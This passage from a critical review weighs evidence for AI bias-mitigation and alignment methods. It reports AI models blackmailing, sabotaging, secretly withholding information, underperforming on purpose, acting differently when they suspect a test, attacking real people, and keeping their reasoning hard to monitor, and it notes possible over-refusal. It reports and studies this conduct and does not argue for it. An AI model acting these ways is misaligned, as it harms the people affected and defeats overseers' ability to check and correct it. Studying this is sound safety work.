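After these steps, a measure of bias based on the gender direction is necessarily zero, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also collected human judgments. They used the vectors to generate 150 pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", and asked ten crowd workers in the United States whether each pair reflected a gender stereotype. At least half of the workers saw a stereotype in 19% of the pairs from the original vectors and in 6% of those from the altered ones. The female counterpart of "doctor" was "nurse" in the original vectors and "physician"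 in the altered ones.

The vectors also remained useful. Scores on two word-similarity tests went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. At least on these tests, the results support the claims that the method significantly reduces bias and preserves useful properties. They do not support the promise about applications, because the team did not test any. The example of a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's was hypothetical.

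Bolukbasi and colleagues also recognised that gender can bring two neutral words close together. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. They called this indirect bias and wrote that it was hard to measure. As evidence that the method reduces it, they listed the occupations closest to "softball". "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five, but "bookkeeper" stayed. This list is too little evidence to support their later statement that the method significantly reduces indirect bias.

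### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of this indirect bias remained in the altered vectors and in GN-GloVe, a second set whose developers had tried to confine gender to one number in each vector during training. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words, according to the original vectors, and had a standard algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others, where guessing would be right about half the time.

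| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After the change, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In the 2016 paper, the average similarity between an occupation and the gender direction, ignoring the sign, was only 0.08, which helps explain why. For an occupation with that value, the vectors before and after the change have a similarity of √(1 − 0.08²), or about 0.997. The method hardly moves such a word, so the word keeps almost all its old neighbours.

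Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods are "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". That fairly describes the gender associations that remain in these words, but some of those associations are not stereotypes. "Bra" and "breastfeeding" were among the most female words, and they belong near each other whatever anyone believes about women. Gonen and Goldberg also chose the most strongly gendered words, so the percentages do not apply to the whole vocabulary. They warn that a program for sorting CVs could pick up on what remains, but they did not build one to see whether it would favour men.

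### A proof that a trace is gone

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method for "perfect linear concept erasure", as its full title puts it, with a mathematical guarantee that holds only for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The average score for women or for men is therefore the score of that group's average vector. If the two average vectors are identical, women and men get the same average score whatever the weights are.

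The researchers proved that linear classifiers can do no better than giving everyone the same prediction if and only if the groups' average vectors are equal. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. On BERT, an older language model from Google, it reduced a standard linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance.

A concept can remain detectable after erasure even when the theorem holds. Suppose that after erasure one number is −1 for half the women, +1 for the other half and 0 for every man. Both averages are zero, so the theorem applies, yet the nonlinear rule "anyone who isn't at zero is a woman" is always right. Even a linear classifier with a single cut-off at 0.5 would classify 75% of people correctly if there were equal numbers of men and women. The theorem allows this because it measures success with convex losses, the kind of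 penalty that standard training methods minimise, and the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. The abstract's statement that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is therefore slightly too broad. The researchers say that they focused on linear erasure, and they suspect that blocking every possible nonlinear method without damaging the vectors is infeasible.

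They also tested whether erasing gender made a decision fairer. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors for their short biographies. For each profession, the researchers compared the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined the gaps into one figure. LEACE lowered this figure from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, as a developer might well do, the gap rose to 0.158, leaving about a third of the improvement even though the theorem still held.

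### Equal averages overall, different averages within a job

One likely reason is that the theorem covers men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while 20% of the men are nurses and 80% are surgeons. Suppose also that one number in each person's vector is 1 for female nurses, 4 for male nurses, −4 for female surgeons and −1 for male surgeons. The average is zero for women (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4) and zero for men (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1). Yet anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the number.

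In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem is unavoidable in a common situation, when a sensitive attribute is statistically associated with what a model should predict. No method can then equalise the averages both overall and within each group while keeping a linear signal for the prediction. They also applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models computed from face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among people who shared the other attribute in the pair.

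They found the same with chest X-rays. The models were meant to help detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE, an attacker who looked at all patients together did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so an ordinary audit might have found nothing wrong. But the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

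He and colleagues point out that LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit it and may not hold for new data. Their variant, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. But they describe its leakage within each diagnosis as close to LEACE's, so its advantage is mainly in accuracy rather than privacy.

### Turning bias features up and down in Claude

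Newer papers on language models make claims much like those of 2016. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) describes a projection method that "enables precise steering of model predictions" and demonstrates it on gender bias.

Five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic was more cautious about its own method in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet from the same sparse autoencoder work, all related to social bias or political views, and turned them up and down. They measured social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability, and with a second set of questions about abortion and immigration.

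The model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, changed little with steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Turning the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature up to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. This feature and one for neutrality tended to reduce bias in all nine categories. But Anthropic picked them out after looking at the results for all 29 features, so their effects need to be tested again.

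Other features had effects that were not evident from their labels. As the researchers turned "Gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5, the score for gender bias rose by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by 3.9%. In preliminary tests on the political questions, prompting had side effects comparable to those of steering.

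Anthropic called the results "mixed" and wrote that steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". This wording fits the evidence better than "precise, surgical change", the phrase used in the Golden Gate announcement for the same technique in the same model. Anthropic also listed the weaknesses of the study, which used only multiple-choice questions, estimated each answer from ten samples, and covered 29 features out of millions.

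### Whether a gain on one bias test carries over

In that study, the results for age, gender and the other seven kinds of bias all came from BBQ and may not hold on another test. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built eight steering vectors, each for a different kind of bias, and tuned them on BBQ. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test, CLEAR-Bias, and 1% on a third, StereoSet. The three tests use different scales, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) warns against comparing bias scores directly across datasets. Even so, a 1% gain is weak support for the phrase "robust bias mitigation" in the title of *Shifting Perspectives*, though its abstract does give all three figures.

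Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, asked whether reducing one kind of bias affects others. They applied four methods to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting bias about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time. Two methods apply the 2016 projection to a language model's activations, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. The third edits the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

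They measured the results with StereoSet. One item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations: a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), its opposite ("He went to college and is a teacher") and an irrelevant sentence about dogs. The stereotype score S is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score L is the percentage on which it prefers at least one of the two sensible continuations to the irrelevant one. The overall score is

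L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50, or 72. If debiasing improves the stereotype score to 55 but lowers coherence to 80, the model gets 80 × 45/50, which is also 72.

The overall score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. The same score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements of the three biases that an experiment did not target. Weight editing reduced the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of its runs, but its training used StereoSet examples, which probably helped. The other methods reduced that score in 35% to 45% of their runs. With only 40 runs per method, 35% to 45% is hard to distinguish from the 50% that random changes would produce.

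This is good evidence that a developer who checks only the targeted bias can miss harm elsewhere. But Chand and colleagues make the stronger claim that "every debiasing intervention comes with trade-offs", although some of their own experiments reduced both the targeted bias and others. The test for religion had only 78 items, so a single score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers acknowledge that small samples may have exaggerated the side effects for religion and gender, and that critics have questioned whether some StereoSet items measure harmful stereotypes.

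The projection method has caused similar trouble in models that match images with text. MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* (2026) explains that removing one bias by projection can amplify another, because it shifts all the other relationships the model has learned. The release announces WRING, a method that rotates part of the model's representation instead of removing it. The subheading says that WRING "avoids creating or amplifying biases", but the text reports only that bias did not increase in other areas. The release gives no figures and doesn't list those areas. It says the method is so far largely limited to one type of model, CLIP.

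### Instructions, evasive answers and further training

Telling a model to avoid stereotypes is the easiest method, but a lower bias score may only mean that the model is evading the questions. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on BBQ and StereoSet, and again on a third test, CrowS-Pairs, with three more models. BBQ includes questions whose text does not reveal the answer, so the unbiased response is that one can't tell. A model that gives this response to everything will look unbiased on those questions but be useless on questions whose text does reveal the answer.

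*Bias after Prompting* (2025) examined whether a model's original biases persist when users give it instructions. In some models, certain prompts weakened the link between the biases before and after prompting, but no prompt did so consistently. One prompt worked fairly well on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but left the link strong in Mistral and Falcon.

The results in *BiasFreeBench* (2025) are more encouraging. This benchmark scores the model's full responses to queries, which is closer to how people use chatbots. A simple prompt reduced bias, and the benefit was greater in larger models. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced other kinds of bias as well as the one it was trained on. Spillover can therefore be helpful, and the pattern that Chand and colleagues found may be specific to their four methods, their small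 models or StereoSet.

LLM judges score many of the experiments on steering and editing, but they have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested RBD-8B, a model trained to criticise a judge's verdicts for four kinds of bias. On three other kinds that its training had not covered, adding its criticism made the judge perform worse than ordinary prompting did in five of nine cases. Most of the reported losses were small, such as a fall in accuracy from 92.4% to 91.4%. The paper's proposed method, which has the judge criticise itself, helped in all nine cases.

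### Accuracy for the group a model serves worst

A fairer outcome is harder to measure than a preference for one sentence over another. One approach is to divide people into groups and measure the model's accuracy on each. Zewe's *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, an MIT announcement from December 2024, describes a method that uses this approach. It finds the training examples that contribute most to errors on the group with the lowest accuracy, removes them and retrains the model.

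The release is based on Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues' *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024). Their main tests used three datasets, one of them for two tasks. The table compares ordinary training with the new method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, with each group weighted equally.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Balanced, before | Balanced, after |
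|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this face young or old? | 56.7% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| Is this person blond? | 45.9% | 90.0% | 82.6% | 91.1% |
| Is this a land bird or a water bird? | 57.9% | 87.2% | 83.4% | 91.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 67.2% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 81.5% |

The gains for the worst group are large and balanced accuracy rose every time, so the headline claim is well supported if "accuracy" means balanced accuracy. In another experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points.

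However, balanced accuracy can rise while some groups lose accuracy. The first task has four groups: young women, young men, old women and old men. Their average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, a total of 12.4 points across the four groups. The group that had been worst off gained at least 18.9 points, so the other three must have lost at least 6.5 points between them. Many people would accept that trade, but the release does not mention it. If the largest groups lost accuracy, accuracy across the whole population could fall.

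The release correctly reports that in one case the method removed about 20,000 fewer examples than balancing the dataset would have. Balancing the face data would have meant discarding 30,000 of its 50,000 examples, while the new method discarded about 10,000. Jain and colleagues call this "only a small number of examples" in their abstract, which understates the removal of a fifth of the data. Many of the examples the method ranked as most harmful had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey, so part of the improvement on this dataset may come from removing mislabeled examples.

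The paper also uses "bias" more broadly than most readers of the release would expect. In the bird task, the model does worst on birds photographed against an unusual background, such as a land bird over water. In the sentence task, words like "not" are the misleading clue. The two face tasks do concern men and women, but the researchers deliberately unbalanced the training data for the age task.

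Zewe's release opens with a model that recommends treatments and makes mistakes about women because most of the patients in its training data were men. It later says that the method "might someday" help prevent misdiagnosis. The wording is suitably cautious, but none of the experiments used medical data. To support the medical example, someone would have to retrain a diagnostic model with the method and count the missed diagnoses in each group of patients.

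## Training models not to scheme and to act well

Debiasing methods usually target one kind of unfairness at a time, whereas alignment training is meant to work even in situations that the developers did not foresee. A claim that alignment training works therefore depends mostly on transfer, meaning whether behaviour that a model learns from one set of examples also appears in very different ones. A model may also behave better in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested.

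Both problems affect two claims by leading AI companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that training had reduced covert behaviour about thirtyfold in two models. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude to give people ethical advice had almost stopped it from committing blackmail or sabotage in tests with fictional scenarios.

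### Rules against covert action

An AI system schemes if it pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Researchers can't observe that directly, so OpenAI and Apollo counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Examples include claiming to have finished work that was never done and deliberately doing badly on a test of abilities. The researchers put models in situations where covert actions would help to achieve a goal, but never told them to take such actions.

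Their method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about a written set of rules in its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it can't keep to the rules. OpenAI worried that a model punished for cheating might learn to cheat more carefully, and hoped that principles would carry over better to new situations. It writes that relying on them "improves generalization", but the announcement gives no results for the same training without the written rules, which would be needed to show this.

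The training used a narrow set of environments in which the model had a reason to break a rule secretly. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. They covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, in settings including software engineering, company offices and strategic games. Different researchers built the tests, using different methods. The table shows the results for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, and how often their reasoning mentioned being tested.

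| | o3, before | o3, after | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became 32 times rarer in o3 and 29 times rarer in o4-mini, so OpenAI's "~30×" is accurate. Further down the page, however, OpenAI calls the same percentages the models' "scheming propensity", which is too strong. The percentages measure covert actions, which can have causes other than scheming. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the covert behaviour was mostly a reaction to the situation, and that there was no evidence of models pursuing misaligned goals over the longer term.

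OpenAI describes the remaining failures as rare but serious. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the rules, and in others it considered them and acted covertly anyway. In very rare cases, it made up new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

The benefit was also much smaller on material closer to everyday use. OpenAI has an internal test of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, with prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for instance by claiming to have improved a user's code when it had not. The training cut the rate of deception on this test by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test use different methods and are not directly comparable, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was not larger. Still, the smaller reduction is more relevant to most people who use ChatGPT, and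 anyone who remembered only "30×" would expect far too much. The announcement gives both results but includes only the 30× figure among its key findings.

Neither organisation's article reports side effects. A model that treats every doubtful case as a violation and refuses when it can't comply might well refuse or escalate a lot of harmless work.

To test whether the effect of the anti-scheming training would last, the researchers trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still less than a tenth of the original 8.7%. Apollo Research also noticed that the model had begun to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

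In another experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor called "GPT-5", then applied the anti-scheming training. (The model never had access to the real GPT-5.) The hidden goal had made covert actions more common even in unrelated tasks. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but a more determined search still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers did not make this model resist the training, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a model that did.

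### Whether the models recognised the tests

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, a low rate of covert actions may not hold outside tests. In an example from Apollo Research, o3 had to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance after learning that an honest grade would prevent its release. It sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment.

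To find out whether reasoning about being tested affects behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed such reasoning and rarer when they inserted it. This is better evidence than comparing samples that mention a test with samples that don't, because those two groups could differ in other ways. For example, a far-fetched scenario might both make the model suspect a test and give it little reason to act covertly.

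The table allows a rough limit on how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. Suppose the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test. Its rate would then have been 4.9% (0.4% plus 4.5%), still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same sum gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. On this worst-case assumption, and if both rows of the table cover the same samples, test awareness accounts for a little over a third of the fall in o3 and about two-thirds of the fall in o4-mini. However, the limit does not cover cases where a model responded to signs of a test without mentioning them.

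Like anti-scheming training, training aimed only at capabilities can make models mention tests more often. OpenAI and Apollo compared an early and a late version of an experimental model trained only for capabilities. The share of samples in which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

OpenAI discloses all this. In its key findings, it warns that greater awareness may confound the results, in the same paragraph where it reports the remaining failures. It later says that greater awareness could explain part of the reduction on the tests "while transferring less to deployment". Apollo Research concludes more firmly that the reduction "appears to be partially driven" by awareness. The results with edited reasoning support this for o3, since awareness lowered covert actions and became more common after training, but they do not show how much awareness contributed. Apart from the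 phrase about scheming propensity, OpenAI claims little more in its announcement than the evidence supports.

### Training on the test and training on advice

Anthropic's work began with a failure called agentic misalignment. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs.

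*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing harmful actions, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4. It used three honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a harmful way of achieving its goal: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

The team first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every new example, but it usually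 discussed the ethics of the choice as well.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Test-like cases, with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

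The comparison between 15% and 3% is good evidence that reasons matter more than actions, because the examples in both sets showed the right action. The team repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

In the last row, the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains what the choice depends on and suggests who should take part in the decision. In the honeypots, the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it.

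Training on the test-like cases improved the honeypot scores but not the results of Anthropic's automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score, ahead of the models trained on either the smaller or the larger test-like set. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can also make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

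The subject of the advice mattered less than the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to better match the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The advice is also related to the tests. To generate it, the team gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that problem. The users in the examples can reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting round oversight, much the same temptation that the model faces in the tests. The team also compared many versions of its training sets on the honeypots, so the honeypots are not a fully held-out test in the usual sense, although Anthropic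 calls them that. The audits are stronger evidence of transfer, but unfortunately the version used was an old one.

### What Anthropic announced

The technical report's introduction says that the advice reduced misalignment "to zero". The report later says that the revision produced a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which implies about 1%. The difference is small, but "zero" is a much stronger claim to make about blackmail than "about 1%".

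Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an announcement for a wider audience, doesn't repeat the figure of zero. It reports a fall to 3%, then immediately says that the advice achieved "the same improvement" as the test-like cases with 28 times less data. But the fall to 3% came from about 30 million tokens, which is ten times the size of the advice set. The factor of 28 comes from comparing the advice set with the larger set of 85 million tokens, which lowered the rate to about 1%.

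According to the announcement, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on cases like those in the test. Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, therefore had the kind of training that failed to improve audit results in the same team's experiments. The announcement's main text mentions such training only for Sonnet 4.5, which it says misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did.

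Scores for the newest models have another weakness, which is that these models may have read about the blackmail scenario in training, as it received a great deal of attention. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments partly to avoid this problem. Anthropic had finished the first stage of the two models' training, on large amounts of text, before it published the scenario, so they could not have read about it. The technical report rightly describes Opus 4.5's score of 0% as a result on the current tests and no guarantee of safety elsewhere. The announcement ends with a warning that Anthropic's audits can't rule out catastrophic actions.

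### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the blackmail came from what models learn before any alignment training. A model trained on a lot of science fiction may treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continue as the AI in such a story would. Sonnet 4 sabotaged a cancer research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

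If that is the cause, training on different documents might help. The team generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. They trained a model on these, then on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could chat. Training on a large collection with an emphasis on stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced the rate of blackmail and other harmful choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

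This result is stronger evidence of transfer than the result with advice, because the stories were not about blackmail or anything like the honeypots. But the model still blackmailed in nearly one run in five, which makes the result less impressive as control. The model that started at 65% had much less alignment training than Sonnet 4, so the two results can't be ranked by their final percentages.

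The models also seemed to learn more than the wording of the constitution. Those that recalled it better tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less often. But the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character the documents describe.

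To see whether the benefit lasts, the team applied reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good responses, to four versions of a small Claude model. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterwards. But this training, like the documents, aimed to make the models less harmful, so it was a milder test of durability than the further training in skills such as coding that OpenAI and Apollo used.

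OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a different result from a similar experiment with a harder test. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and independent work. On those tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

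These early results don't refute Anthropic's, because the documents, the models and the later training all differed. They show that whether an effect "persists through reinforcement learning" may depend on what the reinforcement learning rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest another possible reason for the disagreement. They trained models on documents about a specification, as Anthropic did with its constitution, and then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification they had read about. The documents may therefore work mainly by changing what a model learns from later alignment training, in which case they would do little if the later training taught only problem-solving.

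### "Often generalizes poorly"

Lindsey (2026), the head of a different effort at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, seven months after "Teaching Claude Why". Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

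Lindsey's statement covers the more promising kind of training too, because the constitution documents and stories are meant to shape Claude's character. The two publications therefore can't be reconciled by assuming that Lindsey meant only training on cases like the test, which Kutasov and colleagues had also found to transfer badly. But the statement is a summary judgement in a post about research plans, and "often" leaves room for exceptions, of which the advice data may be one. Several of the May findings also support Lindsey: the model behaved worse under another name, answered differently when a question used "you" instead of "Claude", and still blackmailed in 19% of runs after training on hundreds of millions of tokens about good conduct.

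The clearer exceptions are failures that researchers can define and measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tuned each method on several benchmarks at once while trying to preserve general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with many turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

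That transfer, from one measure of deception to another, covers a shorter distance than the transfer from stories to blackmail. OpenAI and Apollo's result is somewhere in between. Their training against secret rule-breaking reduced sabotage and other covert actions in unfamiliar settings, but helped much less with everyday deception in ChatGPT. The experiments suggest that training transfers best when the new situation involves a similar failure, and that including reasons in the examples can extend its reach. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the same methods over a range of measured distances.

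### When nearly every test arouses suspicion

Test awareness was uncommon in the 2025 study but has since become normal. Even the trained models in that study mentioned a test in only about 5% of samples. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two figures come from different tests and counting methods, so they can't be compared precisely, but the increase is large.

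Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic examined the model's internal activations as well as its words, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Anyone who reads the audits or relies on the risk ratings that developers publish needs that estimate.

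Some arithmetic shows why. Let s be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the others. The measured rate is

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

while the rate in real use will be close to b if the model rarely suspects a test there. Suppose that a model is suspicious in 96% of 1,000 cases and misbehaves in ten, a measured rate of 1%. If suspicion makes no difference, b is also about 1%. If all ten failures occurred in the 40 cases without suspicion, b is 25%. The measured rate is the same either way.

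A perfect score has the same problem. With no failures in 1,000 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If only the 40 cases in which the model didn't suspect a test are a reliable guide to ordinary behaviour, the limit rises to about 7%. When a model suspects it is being tested, a low measured failure rate is compatible with either equally good or much worse behaviour in real use. The suspicion weakens the evidence of good behaviour, but it is not itself evidence of misconduct.

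Researchers can narrow the range by changing a model's suspicion that it is being tested and observing how it behaves. OpenAI and Apollo did this by editing o3's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes how Lindsey's team did it with a steering vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%. When the team subtracted a vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

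The DeepMind researchers conclude that the original tests had been measuring awareness instead of alignment. That goes too far, because the model still behaved well about 92% of the time with its awareness partly suppressed, and some of that may be due to its alignment training. Without any awareness, the rate of bad behaviour could be higher than the 8% observed, because the suppression was only partial. It could also be lower, because steering can change behaviour merely by disturbing a model, as Luo and colleagues found with random vectors. The experiment does establish that the original 0% should not have been taken at face value.

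Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. During a security test by the UK institute in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

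Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against discounting bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model knew it was a test. They treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model reasons about simulations. Their findings also mean that a measured rate of bad behaviour may need correcting up or down. Believing that a situation was unreal made o3 more honest and seems to have made Mythos 5 more reckless, so the effect of this belief needs to be measured separately for each model and type of test.

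That measurement is becoming harder to make. The 2025 study relied on models' written reasoning, some of which Apollo Research already found hard to interpret because it was long and used words in unusual ways. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK institute's article, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

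## How often papers and press releases overstate results

Seven well-known cases of claimed control, from steering vectors to anti-scheming training, can't show how common overstatement is. Researchers tend to re-test a method because it is famous or because its claims look doubtful, so the papers they re-test are not typical. Even a random sample of seven papers would be too small. If four of them had overstated abstracts, the 95% interval for the share of overstated abstracts in the whole field would run from 18% to 90%. A useful estimate needs a large sample, drawn by someone who doesn't know how the claims turned out, and a single rule for judging every claim.

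A few studies provide evidence about how often papers and press releases overstate results in machine learning, or in science generally, but none counts claims of control over AI models separately.

### Ten thousand claims and eight models

In January 2026, James and colleagues used eight open language models to score 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They took the claims from sentences in each abstract and introduction that stated the paper's own findings or contributions. The models searched the rest of the paper for text, tables and figures that supported each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model scored the claim once with this evidence alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews.

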